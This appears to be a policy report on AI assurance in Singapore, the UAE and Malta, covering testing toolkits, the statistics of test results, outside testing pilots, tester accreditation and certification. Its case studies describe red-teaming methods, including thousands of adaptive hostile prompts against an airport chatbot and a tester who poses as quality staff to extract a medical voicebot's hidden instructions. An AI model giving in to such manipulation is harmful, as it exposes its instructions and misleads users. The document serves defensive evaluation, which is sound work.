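The tester needs complete logs and a list of permitted actions, as well as safe copies of the systems the agent uses. These copies have to be realistic. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, drew this lesson from a joint agent-testing exercise that Singapore led. Realistic tools cause fewer technical errors and may make the model less likely to recognise the simulation.

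Both kits complement the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which covers how an organisation should deploy agents. IMDA published the framework in January 2026 and updated it with case studies in May. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2026) summarises the framework's first recommendation as choosing suitable tasks and limiting in advance which tools and systems the agent can use. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* explains that humans remain accountable for what the agent does. According to LatticeFlow AI, the framework's controls include human approval for payments and deletions, and tests of whether the agent uses the right tools in the right order.

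The October kit lets organisations check that such limits hold in practice. For the shop, the framework would recommend restricting the agent to one customer's records at a time, and the shop could use the kit to test whether the restriction worked. The January kit is still useful for the parts of an agent that resemble a chatbot, such as the answers it writes. It expands the testing section of a 2024 framework for generative AI.

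### What a test result means

Suppose a tester sends 300 prompts to a government chatbot and experts find 6 bad answers. These numbers, like all the others in this example, are invented. The failure rate is 2%, but another 300 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

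Here *p* is the observed rate (0.02), *n* is the number of prompts (300) and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. If the agency had decided in advance to accept a failure rate of up to 3%, this test would not settle whether the chatbot passed. At the same observed rate, the agency would need about 1,100 prompts to bring the top of the interval below 3%.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the true failure rate. If that rate is *r*, the chance of no failures in 300 prompts is (1−*r*)³⁰⁰. This is about 5% when *r* is 1%, so a clean result still allows a true rate of about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, and no failures in 50 would allow a true rate of almost 6%. Fifty prompts are adequate for a first look but provide weak evidence for a hard gate on self-harm.

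Detecting very rare failures takes far more prompts. A footnote in IMDA's kit puts the number needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence at roughly 10,000, but the correct figure is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 63%.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but testers often write a few questions and have a language model produce variations. If the 300 prompts were 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the wordings of each question tended to fail together (with a correlation of 0.5), the test might be worth only about 55 independent prompts. The interval would then stretch from about 0.4% to 10%.

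The automatic grader can do even more damage. The table shows what three graders would typically report for the same 300 answers, 6 of which are actually bad.

| Grader | Answers marked bad | Reported rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who make no mistakes | 6 | 2.0% | 0.9% to 4.3% |
| Model that catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 3% of good ones | 14 | 4.7% | 2.8% to 7.7% |
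| Model that catches half of bad answers and flags no good ones | 3 | 1.0% | 0.3% to 2.9% |

The strict grader finds about five of the six real failures but also wrongly fails nine of the 294 good answers, because even a small error rate adds up over that many. With the lenient grader, the chatbot would meet the agency's 3% limit. The strict grader's interval does not contain the correct 2%, since the formula accounts for chance but not for grading errors.

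A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then dividing by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the strict grader, the corrected rate is (4.7 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or about 2.2%. This result is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were really 4% instead of 3%, the corrected rate would be 0.9%.

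To estimate these rates, experts should mark a random sample of the answers the grader accepted as well as some it rejected. If they mark only rejected answers, they will find the false alarms but not the missed failures. IMDA also warns that language models used as judges can be inconsistent and tend to prefer longer answers, and recommends that experts check a sample.

### How a toolkit can fail

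Benchmarks become less useful over time. Moonshot's original tests included some from HELM and BIG-bench, two well-known public collections, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot Primer* (2024). This made results easy to compare, but a model may have been trained on public questions and their answers. The usual signs of an outdated benchmark are that almost every application gets a top grade, or that scores fall when testers write new questions of the same difficulty. A testbed should therefore keep some questions private and replace them regularly. Graders also become outdated, and a judge from 2024 may miss a subtle error by a model from 2026.

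Singapore designed AI Verify for self-testing so that companies could keep their models and data to themselves, which probably made them more willing to take part. But a company that tests itself can choose the easiest prompts, or run a test repeatedly and publish the best result. If a chatbot fails on 2% of prompts, it has a 13% chance of passing all 100 prompts in a run. Over five runs with fresh prompts, the chance of at least one run without a failure is about 51%. Outsiders should be suspicious if a report omits the number of runs, has many "not applicable" answers or cannot be reproduced. The best remedy is to have someone else run the test. Failing that, the company could register its test plan in advance and publish every run.

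Some reports give a score but no threshold, the problem that AIDX Tech raised after testing the HealthHub assistant. Even when a threshold is stated, many failures can remain. Litmus, a service that Singaporean government agencies use to test their applications, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses, so an application could pass with 80 unsafe ones. Its developers partly address this by investigating every failure on the most serious topics, whatever the overall score. A toolkit should require the company to report its threshold, the date it was set and any remaining failures.

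The hardest weakness to spot in a testing kit is a harm missing from its list of risks. One application in Singapore's 2026 sandbox is a chatbot that gives emotional support to children and young people. A child might come to depend on it too much, which does not fit neatly under any of the kit's five risks. Such gaps tend to appear as complaints or incidents that match no heading in the test report. IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) tells participants that its list is not exhaustive and suggests other concerns, including health, money and a lack of human oversight. A testbed could go further by comparing complaints with its list every few months and adding tests for whatever is missing.

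### Who uses the tools

Evidence of AI Verify's use is patchy. Ten organisations had tested it or commented on it by its launch in 2022. One of them, the technology company NCS, says in IMDA's *Quotes from Industry and Partners* that it tried an early version on a transport project. The pilot then attracted interest from over 50 companies, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023), though "interest" could mean anything from a download to a full test.

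The Foundation started in 2023 with more than 50 general members and now has over 200. Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Microsoft are among its premier members. Their membership is good evidence that large companies want a say in the Foundation's work, but it doesn't show that they run tests, since companies can join without doing so.

The AI Verify Foundation has published 13 packages on PyPI, the main library of software in the Python programming language. DepScope's *aiverify-test-engine*, an undated record, shows 112 downloads a week for the package that the other AI Verify tests depend on. That is a small number, and some of the downloads may come from automated systems, but the figure also misses people who copy the code from elsewhere or reuse a copy they already have.

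The most concrete sign of reuse comes from the Netherlands. MinBZK's *AI Verify technical tests* describes how developers at the Dutch interior ministry could run Singapore's fairness and explainability tests inside their own system and add others. The developers valued being able to take separate parts of the toolkit, which is a good reason to build one in modules. The document is a technical record and does not commit the Dutch government to the rest of AI Verify.

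The 30 applications tested in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox by May 2026 came from 12 "geographies", according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). Participants do not have to follow the Starter Kit or use Moonshot, so the number who used Moonshot may be much lower than 30.

Singapore may not know the true figure, because companies run the software on their own computers and can keep the results private. A country that wants better numbers could ask users to register each completed test voluntarily, giving only the type of application, the version of the toolkit and whether the test led to a change.

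## Testing live applications with outside testers

Since February 2025, Singapore has been introducing companies to specialist firms that test their applications, which avoids the main weaknesses of self-testing. It began with the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ended that May, and continued with the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which is still open.

### How the pilot worked

Singapore launched the pilot in Paris on 11 February, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025). The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) reports that companies signed up that month and the tests took place in March and April.

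The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) sets out the pilot's rules. An application had to use a language model or a similar model for images or sound, and it had to be in use already or being prepared for use. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or ran the application. The tester also had to run technical tests on the whole application, so a review of company policies did not count.

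About half of the 33 participants came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Some already had a partner, and the Foundation matched the others with one. Only five of the 17 applications served the public. Nine of the 17 were in full use, seven were available to a limited group and one was still in testing.

Each deployer, the organisation using the application, named the risks that worried it most and chose some of them for testing. Inaccuracy was a concern in at least 15 of the 17 cases, far more than any other risk. Standard Chartered and its tester, PwC, started from a long list of AI risks and rated each one. The bank uses its application to draft emails to wealthy clients, and one of its main worries was that a draft might break the rules on investment advice. Fourtitude, which has a customer service chatbot for Malaysian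 public bodies and utilities, started from what would upset its users. Its tester, AIDX, wrote hostile prompts about Malaysian religious, racial and cultural sensitivities. The Foundation found that starting from a long list was more reassuring where a regulator might ask questions, but that Fourtitude's approach was often faster.

The pairs then had to turn each risk into something they could measure, which was harder than it sounds. Many testers use a metric called "faithfulness", which compares an answer with its source documents. One version requires the documents to support every statement, while another requires only that they don't contradict any. If an airport's documents give a lounge's opening hours but no price, and the chatbot makes up a price, the answer fails the first version and passes the second. A buyer who sees "95% faithful" in a test report should ask which version the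 tester used.

Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds. The Foundation published no fees. IMDA later warned companies that a testing firm might want paid work if it had already done a test "for free in the pilot or sandbox", which suggests that some firms worked without charge in the hope of finding customers. Neither IMDA nor the Foundation asked to see the test results. They published the methods and lessons in a main report and 17 case studies.

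### What the testers learned

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding realistic test data, the most common difficulty reported. A bank's past records may be confidential, and records for a new kind of task may not exist. Only five pairs used standard benchmarks, mostly for general risks such as toxic content. Nine used data specific to the application, and ten simulated unusual situations.

Several testers used AI to help create test data. Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot. Resaro corrupted 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant, for instance by deleting values or inserting wrong numbers. Both methods are quick, but questions written from a document tend to share its vocabulary and be answerable from it, while real drivers will also use different words and ask about things the document does not cover.

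Generated questions can also be ambiguous. When Resaro later tested LawNet AI, a Singaporean legal research tool, it found that slightly reframing a legal question could change the correct answer. Each question therefore needs enough context to have one right answer, as Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* explains.

Another lesson was to test an application's intermediate steps as well as its final output. Advai, a British firm, attacked a scam-checking service that works in several steps, and could aim its attacks better because it knew what each step passed to the next. Testing the intermediate steps also helps a developer find the cause of a bad answer. But it takes more work, and four pairs could not see enough of those steps to test them properly.

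Testers used language models as graders in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the Foundation's text and table give different counts). This makes large tests practical, since no hospital can spare doctors to mark 10,000 answers. But a grader can start making mistakes without anyone noticing, and its instructions take trial and error to get right. Leigh Bates of PwC warned that a grader from the same model family as the application might favour the application's answers, though he had not seen this happen in PwC's own tests. When the output is a number or a date, a simple program can often mark it more cheaply and transparently.

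Experts were still needed at every stage. They chose the risks, wrote or corrected the reference answers, checked the automatic graders and interpreted the results. Organisations knew this in theory but underestimated how much time their experts would have to spend. Planners should probably reserve that time before signing a contract with a tester.

Some of the pilot's advice was unsound. The Starter Kit's mistaken figure of 10,000 prompts for detecting very rare failures had already appeared in the pilot's main report, in a guest article by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI. IMDA called the pilot "a rich source of insights" for the kit. A statistician should have reviewed both the report and the kit.

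### Four applications, from risk to repair

The four case studies below include one of the programme's most careful tests and the clearest example of a repair, but none gives a failure rate.

| Application | Main risks | Measure | Published result | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summariser (2025) | Wrong facts or wrong follow-up advice | Agreement with experts' answers | Confidential | No repair reported |
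| Airport chatbot (2025) | Harmful answers, invented facts, needless refusals | Attempts needed to obtain a harmful answer; rates set by automatic graders | No figures | No specific repair reported |
| Recruitment agent (2026) | Bias, harmful content, data leaks | Score gaps between groups; whether any attack succeeded | No figures | Staff training and new development procedures |
| Medical training voicebot (2026) | Manipulation, breaking character | Experts' judgement before and after repairs | In words only | Developers repaired it and the tester tried again |

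SoftServe tested the medical summariser for colonoscopies at Changi General Hospital by turning the American guidelines into a small program that calculated the correct recommendation from a set of facts. SoftServe could then check whether the system's advice followed from the system's own facts. The program lacked some unusual cases, so a few of the mismatches came from faults in the test.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) contains one finding that other hospitals can use: extracting one fact at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. SoftServe and the hospital also suggested showing the source sentence for each fact so that a doctor could check it quickly.

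The pilot used about 100 reports, and they mentioned 1,000 as a possible size for a later test. If the system got 95% of the reports right (a hypothetical figure), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98% with 100 reports, and from 93.5% to 96% with 1,000. A test with 100 reports would be too small to distinguish a system that fails on one report in ten from one that fails on one in thirty.

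AskMax is a chatbot that answers travellers' questions for Changi Airport Group. The Paris firm PRISM Eval sent it about 27,000 hostile prompts, adapting them to its replies. A language model graded each reply from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, detailed harmful information, and a grade of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. PRISM Eval measured how many steps an attack needed on average, but nobody had settled how many it should take for a public chatbot to be safe enough. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with bare models, but the comparison is of limited use because those models lack AskMax's filters.

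Guardrails AI simulated about 100 ordinary conversations on each topic. It used three automatic graders to check for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. The graders needed three or four rounds of adjustment before they matched what the airport wanted. Including a refusal grader was a good idea because a chatbot can score perfectly on safety by refusing every question.

PRISM Eval and the airport's team each spent about 50 hours on the hostile tests, and the chatbot's developer needed about a week to connect the two systems. They planned to measure, improve and measure again, but the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) does not identify any improvement or report a second measurement.

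Savos, a recruitment agent made by the Singaporean company impress.ai, scores résumés and interviews job applicants by chat, with no person supervising the interviews. Asenion attacked the interviewer with hostile prompts. If one attack succeeded, Asenion counted that risk as a failure and stopped testing it. If none did, it continued until it could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was at most 1%, which takes about 300 prompts. Stopping at the first success saves money, but the developer does not learn how often the attack works.

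To test for bias, Asenion calculated *impact ratios*, which New York City requires for automated hiring tools. The ratio is the share of one group that gets a high score, divided by the same share for the group that does best. If 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men score highly, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 75%. That is below the 80% threshold that Asenion's predecessor, Fairly AI, applied to another hiring tool in the pilot, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025). With only 100 people in each group, though, a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

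Asenion used a library of 50,000 artificial résumés and made another set to match Singapore's population. This solved the data problem and protected real applicants, but artificial résumés may lack the clues to a person's background that real ones contain, such as a school or a career break.

The AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* reports neither the ratios nor the share of tests that Savos passed. It does report the time spent, which was about 100 hours for impress.ai and 120 for Asenion over four months. Much of that time went into building a way to test the product, because the interviewer worked only through a normal user login. Afterwards impress.ai trained its whole staff and began listing the risks of certain features in its product plans, but these changes in how the company works do not show whether Savos became fairer.

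A medical school at Nanyang Technological University uses a voicebot that plays a patient so students can practise asking questions and showing empathy. Knovel Engineering tested the voicebot by telling it that the simulation was over, posing as a member of the quality team to try to get its hidden instructions, and suggesting false details about the patient's history. Knovel also asked it 29 clinical questions in warm, neutral and curt voices, in English and Chinese.

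The school's fixes made the voicebot more resistant to manipulation but also made its handling of the two languages unstable. Knovel found the instability because it repeated the wider tests as well as the ones that had failed. The student's tone of voice made no difference to the simulated patient's behaviour, which is a serious limitation in a tool for teaching empathy. The AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* gives no rates for these results, so a reader cannot tell how much the resistance to manipulation improved.

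### The permanent sandbox

IMDA opened the Global AI Assurance Sandbox on 7 July 2025. An application has to offer the organisers something new, such as an industry or a risk that the pilot did not cover. IMDA charges nothing for advice or introductions, and the deployer and the tester agree on any fee between themselves. At the launch, IMDA was working on a subsidy for part of the deployer's costs, with preference for testing done in Singapore. Regulators may observe unless the participant objects, and the application does not receive a certification at the end.

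The AI Verify Foundation announced in May 2026 that a total of 30 applications had been tested. Its *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 case studies from 2025 and 13 from 2026, so the total appears to include the pilot. If so, the permanent sandbox added 13 applications in its first ten months.

Those 13 applications are more varied than the pilot's. They include an accounting product that uses agents, a chatbot for children and a tool for detecting misinformation. Guardrails AI tested a chatbot from Changi General Hospital, which also took part in the pilot. The chatbot answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses. Vulcan tested an internal chatbot for a Thai bank's technology arm, with tests in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters.

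The list also gives some idea of the testing market that IMDA hopes to develop. Eight firms tested the 13 applications, and seven of them had taken part in the pilot. AIDX, Knovel and Vulcan together tested eight of the 13. Nine of the pilot's 16 testing firms do not appear in the second group. They may have found customers elsewhere, but so far the sandbox has relied on a few firms. Among the deployers, the hospital and the technology company NCS both returned with different applications, a modest sign that they found the first round worthwhile.

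### How far to trust the case studies

The companies in these schemes volunteered, and a company that knows its application is poor has little reason to do so. A good case study is also useful advertising. In *Savos featured in AI Verify Foundation’s Global AI Assurance Case Studies* (2026), impress.ai described the exercise as the kind of scrutiny that its customers increasingly expect. IMDA's preference for new kinds of application makes the group even less typical. Nobody could use the 30 cases to estimate how often AI applications in Singapore fail, even with every result published.

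The participants also write the case studies. IMDA asks them to publish "limited details (not actual test results)", so the studies omit the numbers by design. This is reasonable, because few companies would volunteer to publicise their faults, and a detailed account of a successful attack would help the next attacker. But IMDA could collect the results in confidence and publish totals, such as how many applications missed their own thresholds and how many met them after repairs. It does not ask for the results, so it cannot know these totals itself.

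There is also no comparison group of similar, untested applications. Developers repair and update their products all the time, so an application that improved during the three months might have improved without an outside tester. Retesting can also mislead, because a language model's answers vary and it may pass the second time by luck. A tester should use fresh prompts of the same kind for the second round, or run each prompt many times.

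The case studies also end too early to show whether testing prevented harm. IMDA's outline for them covers risks, test design, difficulties and effort, but not complaints or incidents after the test. A follow-up after a year would be cheap, and a testbed could make it a condition of joining.

The case studies are still worth reading for anyone planning a similar scheme. They show that outsiders can test a live application in a few months at moderate cost, and they describe practical problems that a planner would otherwise discover late.

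### A study that could show less harm

Before measuring harm, a testbed could check whether its testers find faults at all. It could plant known faults in a copy of an application and count how many each firm finds. It could also give two firms the same application and the same list of risks, and compare their results. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the pilot wanted a system to get the same result from any two testers. The pilot could not show whether this happens, because the two firms at Changi Airport tested the same chatbot largely for different risks.

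The organisers would need a randomised trial to find out whether outside testing reduces harm. They could invite more applications than they can test at once and draw lots to decide which go first. The others would wait a year while continuing their usual internal checks, so the trial would measure what the outside tester adds. Applications that could seriously injure someone should skip the lottery and be tested immediately.

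Both groups would record complaints and incidents the same way. Reviewers who did not know which applications had been tested would grade a random sample of real answers from each. They should also record which errors reached a patient or customer, since a wrong summary that a doctor corrects does less damage than one that nobody checks. NIST took a related approach in its ARIA pilot, combining model tests, red teaming and field tests with human users, but the pilot did not measure the effect of testing on later harm.

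The number of applications would matter more than the number of answers. As an illustration, assume that untested applications give bad answers 4% of the time on average and that this rate varies between applications with a standard deviation of three percentage points. With *n* applications in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

2.8 × 3 × √(2/*n*) percentage points.

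With 15 applications in each group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a fall only if it were at least 3.1 percentage points, which means testing would have to prevent more than three-quarters of the bad answers. Detecting a fall by half, from 4% to 2%, would take about 36 applications in each group. If the reviewers also measured every application at the start, and the early rates predicted the later ones fairly well (a correlation of 0.7), about 18 in each group would be enough.

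A small state could test thirty-six applications, especially if it starts with its own agencies. A government can decide the order in which its agencies receive outside tests and require them all to keep the same records, which it cannot easily ask of private volunteers.

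## Accrediting testers and certifying AI systems

A hospital that wants an outside test of its chatbot has to find a competent tester, and if it is buying the chatbot, it also has to decide whether to believe the seller. A government can help with the first problem by *accrediting* testers, which means formally recognizing them as competent, and with the second by *certifying* the AI system itself. Singapore accredits testers, and the UAE has set up a lab to certify systems. In 2018, Malta, a much smaller country than either, began building a scheme that did both.

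### What each promises a buyer

A buyer who hires an accredited firm still has to choose which risks to test for, read the report and decide whether the failure rate is acceptable. A certificate saves the buyer most of that work, provided the certifier tested for the right things and set a sensible pass mark. But a certifier needs a different pass mark for each kind of product, and it will share the blame if a certified system hurts someone. For a government with few technical staff, checking five testing firms is much more manageable than testing thousands of systems.

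*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) explains why buyers need help judging AI systems. Some qualities, such as fairness, become visible only after many observations, which a single customer cannot make. Others, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system, cannot be seen from outside the company. A certifier can examine both, but it may certify systems that do not meet its criteria, or choose criteria that do little to solve the problem the scheme was meant to address.

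The value of a certificate depends heavily on the certifier's skill, but certificates from a good lab and a poor one could look identical. Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault. A lab that catches 80% of the faulty systems and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones will certify 800 systems, 40 of them faulty. Choosing a certified system then cuts a buyer's risk of getting a faulty one from 20% to 5%. If the lab catches only half of the faulty systems, it will certify 860, and almost 12% of those will be faulty.

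Some evidence from other fields suggests that certification can work. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, in which certified companies were more likely to have the required practices, and companies with those practices had better environmental results. These are correlations, and careful companies may also be more likely to seek certification.

### Singapore's accreditation programme

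Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) on 18 May 2026. According to EDB, the AI Verify Foundation, which runs the programme, said that businesses struggled to identify capable testing firms because nobody had clearly defined what made a firm qualified. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reported that Teo wanted the scheme to set standards and give people confidence in the testers themselves.

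The programme is for firms that test generative AI applications as a service, so a company that only sells testing software cannot join. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out what the assessors examine:

- **Technical competence:** whether the firm can deliver the particular tests it offers, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit.
- **Good standing:** the firm's track record, and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
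- **Finances:** whether the firm is likely to stay in business.
- **Operations:** whether it has the capacity to take on work.
- **Business scope:** whether its declared services match what it can actually do.

The Foundation charges no fees and may introduce accredited firms to customers. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm has to reapply and meet the standard in force at that time.

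On 14 October 2026 the Foundation accredited its first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had already tested applications in Singapore's assurance pilot or sandbox, and were among six firms that the AI Verify Foundation (2026) named as interested in May. The sixth, Asenion, was not in the first group, though it may not have applied in time. Starting with firms whose work they knew was sensible, but it means the first round is weak evidence that the organisers can tell good testers from bad ones among firms they don't know. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, has encouraged more experienced firms to apply.

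Ng also stressed that the Foundation recognises each firm only for specific kinds of test, AsiaOne reported, so a bank should check that a firm's accreditation covers the test it needs. The Foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe. Accreditation excludes newly emerging risks, differences between the tested set-up and the one in use, and problems caused by connecting the system to other companies' software. The last exclusion is a large one for AI agents, which do much of their work through other software.

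Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion said in May that accreditation would let testers prove their competence, consistency and independence. The criteria the Foundation published before the launch cover competence well but do not include independence. The Foundation also did not explain whether a firm has to find faults in a practical exam or only document its methods. An application with planted faults would make a good entrance test.

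### The UAE's lab and its mark

The UAE's National AI Test and Validation Lab, announced in May 2026, is meant to judge the systems themselves. The Cyber Security Council governs it. Open Innovation AI and Cisco provide the technology, and a fourth organisation, Emircom, is also a partner. According to the launch statement from Open Innovation AI, the lab assesses six areas:

- **Model security:** robustness and safety.
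- **Threat defence:** resistance to hostile prompts, including hidden instructions.
- **Data integrity:** leaks and threats to privacy.
- **Supply-chain security:** whether someone has tampered with the model.
- **Agent autonomy:** the risks that arise when an agent uses tools.
- **Regulatory compliance:** Emirati rules on AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity.

A system that passes receives a national certification mark. The lab is meant to serve customers including government bodies, banks, hospitals, energy companies and Emirati AI developers who want to show that a product meets national requirements before they sell it. The partners did not announce that anyone would need the mark to sell or use an AI system.

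Four of the six areas are clearly about security. Accuracy and fairness are not among them, although inaccuracy was by far the most common worry among the organisations in Singapore's pilot. A medical chatbot could resist every attack and still recommend the wrong dose. The Cyber Security Council is a reasonable body to judge security, but its chairman, Mohamed Al-Kuwaiti, promised the lab would ensure that every AI model in the economy was "secure, trustworthy and aligned with our national policies". A patient could easily take that promise to mean that the chatbot's answers are correct.

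The lab also draws on ISO 42001, NIST's AI risk framework, and lists of known attacks and weaknesses from the computer security organisations MITRE and OWASP. These international frameworks help testers decide what to look for. But ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and the other documents are guidance or catalogues, so the lab has to decide for itself how many successful attacks are too many.

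It does not seem to have published those limits, or the number of systems it has certified. The launch statement includes neither, and TradeArabia's *UAE sets up National AI Test and Validation Lab* repeats the statement's facts without adding figures. The partners said in May that the lab was already operating and would grow within months to analyse tens of thousands of agents a year. At 50 hours each, the lower end of what many pairs spent in Singapore's pilot, even 10,000 agents would require 500,000 hours, or about 280 people working full time.

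The lab will therefore have to automate nearly everything, and the partners say it will. Automation suits the search for known security weaknesses, because a machine can repeat it cheaply every week. It is much less suitable for judging whether a particular agent does its job properly, since Singapore's testers needed experts at every stage of that work. A certifier could reasonably use both methods, but should give the two kinds of test different certification marks.

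### Malta's early start

Malta offers a partial test of whether being first brings customers. In 2018 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) introduced voluntary certification for blockchain systems, which keep shared records without a central owner. MDIA's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) announced an extension to AI that would be "the world's first national AI certification programme". Three of the authority's leaders, Ellul, McCarthy and Sammut, wrote in an academic paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that they knew of no earlier framework of its kind from a national authority with legal powers.

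MDIA approved private firms as systems auditors, and a company that wanted a certificate hired one of them. The auditor examined the system's security, availability, confidentiality, data protection and accuracy of processing, and MDIA relied heavily on the auditor's opinion when deciding whether to issue the certificate. The accounting firm BDO Malta describes two types of audit. One usually took place when a company applied, and the other was repeated periodically to check whether the company's controls had worked over a period of time.

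Malta had certified at least five systems auditors, according to Business Today's *Malta Digital Innovation Authority certifies fifth systems auditor for innovative technologies*, but evidence of customers is much harder to find. MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 gives no number of certified AI systems. It does give figures for other activities, including nine applications from individual technical experts, ten active applications in a technology sandbox, and robotics sessions at 30 summer-school centres. One annual report doesn't prove that few systems were certified earlier, but the authority would probably have mentioned it if it had certified many.

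MDIA also reviewed the scheme and proposed a framework that would take more account of risk, according to the OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025). MDIA's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* (December 2023) gave guidelines for the new version. The Maltese government's *The Technology Assessment Recognition Framework (TARF)* lists four levels that companies can now choose from: self-assessment, a sandbox, a technology review and full assurance. Each level builds on the one below. A company can get an acknowledgement for a self-assessment and a "mark of credit" for the middle levels, so it no longer needs a full audit to show customers some form of recognition. Low demand for the full audit could explain the change, although MDIA does not give that as its reason.

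Demand was most likely weak because nobody had to have a certificate. MDIA recommended that each sector's regulator decide whether to require one, for instance as a condition of a financial licence, according to MaltaCEOs' *How MDIA's certification can give you peace of mind about your technology*. MDIA's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, told Camilleri Clarke in *Malta at the forefront of technology certification* that this might change as EU policy developed. The EU then passed the AI Act, and Malta made MDIA the lead authority for enforcing it.

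Singapore and the UAE may fare differently from Malta, whose scheme began with blockchain and whose home market is tiny. Singapore's programme is free for testers, and the Emirati state is a large customer that could require the mark in its own contracts. Still, Malta had a law, a public authority and approved auditors, and these do not appear to have been enough to secure take-up. Before designing a certificate, a government that wants take-up should find buyers who will ask for it, starting with its own agencies.

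### How these schemes fail

Companies pay the people who check them, which is a long-standing problem in auditing. In Singapore's sandbox, the company and the tester agree on the fee between themselves. In Malta, according to MDIA, a company could hire any registered auditor. A strict tester may lose customers to a lenient one. Some firms also sell advice to the companies they might test. PwC UK (2025) launched independent assurance for AI systems to complement its existing advice on AI risks, and described the two services as distinct. Its sister firm in Singapore is one of the five accredited testers. None of this shows that any of these firms has softened a report.

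The warning signs of lenient testing are a tester whose clients almost always pass, companies that change testers after a bad report, and serious faults discovered soon after a clean one. Testers depend on their reputation for business, and an accredited firm could lose its status at the next renewal, but these risks deter leniency only if someone checks the work. Suppose a firm is too lenient in 5 of its 20 tests in a year. If the Foundation had another firm repeat two of the 20, chosen at random, it would pick at least one of the lenient tests 45% of the time. With four repeats, the chance would be 72%. The Foundation could also collect the fees itself and assign testers at random, and it should bar a firm from testing any system that the firm helped to design. With only five accredited testers, it might sometimes need to bring one in from abroad.

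The UAE's lab has a different conflict of interest, because the companies that help run it also sell security products. Its automated attacks come from Cisco AI Defense and Open Innovation AI's OI AI Security. A company that already uses one of these products can find and fix the weaknesses the lab will look for, while a company with a rival product may have to guess. Outsiders might notice that the two partners' customers pass unusually often, or that certified systems fail when attacked with other tools. There is a good argument for involving vendors, who have engineers and up-to-date attacks that a government would struggle to develop alone. The council could keep these benefits and reduce the conflict by publishing the pass criteria, adding attacks from a third company and leaving every certification decision to its own staff. It should also send the partners' own AI products to an outside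 tester.

Certificates also often go out of date before they expire. If a developer updates a certified chatbot four times in a year and each update has a 10% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault is 34%. Repairs can also cause problems, as they did with the voicebot at Nanyang Technological University. The simplest sign of an outdated certificate is that the version in use differs from the one the lab tested.

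Singapore's 12-month limit does not solve this, because it applies to the testing firm rather than the system tested. The Foundation states that its scheme does not cover changes made to a system after the test. In the UAE, Open Innovation AI's chief executive, Abed Benaichouche, said that securing AI "cannot be a one-time exercise" and promised continuous testing, but the partners did not announce when a mark would expire or what would cancel it.

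A certifier should put the version number on the certificate and list the changes or events that require a new test, including a new underlying model, a new tool for an agent, a different group of users and a serious incident. Cihon and colleagues recommend continuous assessment but also warn that burdensome checks can drive away companies that would have passed. A sensible compromise is to run a short automated test after every update and repeat the full test only after one of the listed changes or events. If the developer does not report an update within a few days of releasing it, the certifier should suspend the certificate.

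Finally, a mark may be worthless abroad. When they launched their schemes, neither the AI Verify Foundation nor the Cyber Security Council named a foreign regulator that would accept them. A customer or regulator abroad may then ask an exporter to test for the same risks again. The usual remedy is mutual recognition, in which each country agrees to accept the other's approved testers or certificates.

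Such an agreement is easier to reach when both countries use the same standard. The British and Dutch national accreditation bodies have both accredited BSI, a British certification company, to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, and both could judge it against the same published document (BSI, 2025). A foreign authority that wanted to rely on Singapore's testers would first have to study Singapore's own Starter Kit, at least until there is an international equivalent, such as the testing standard Enterprise Singapore is promoting.

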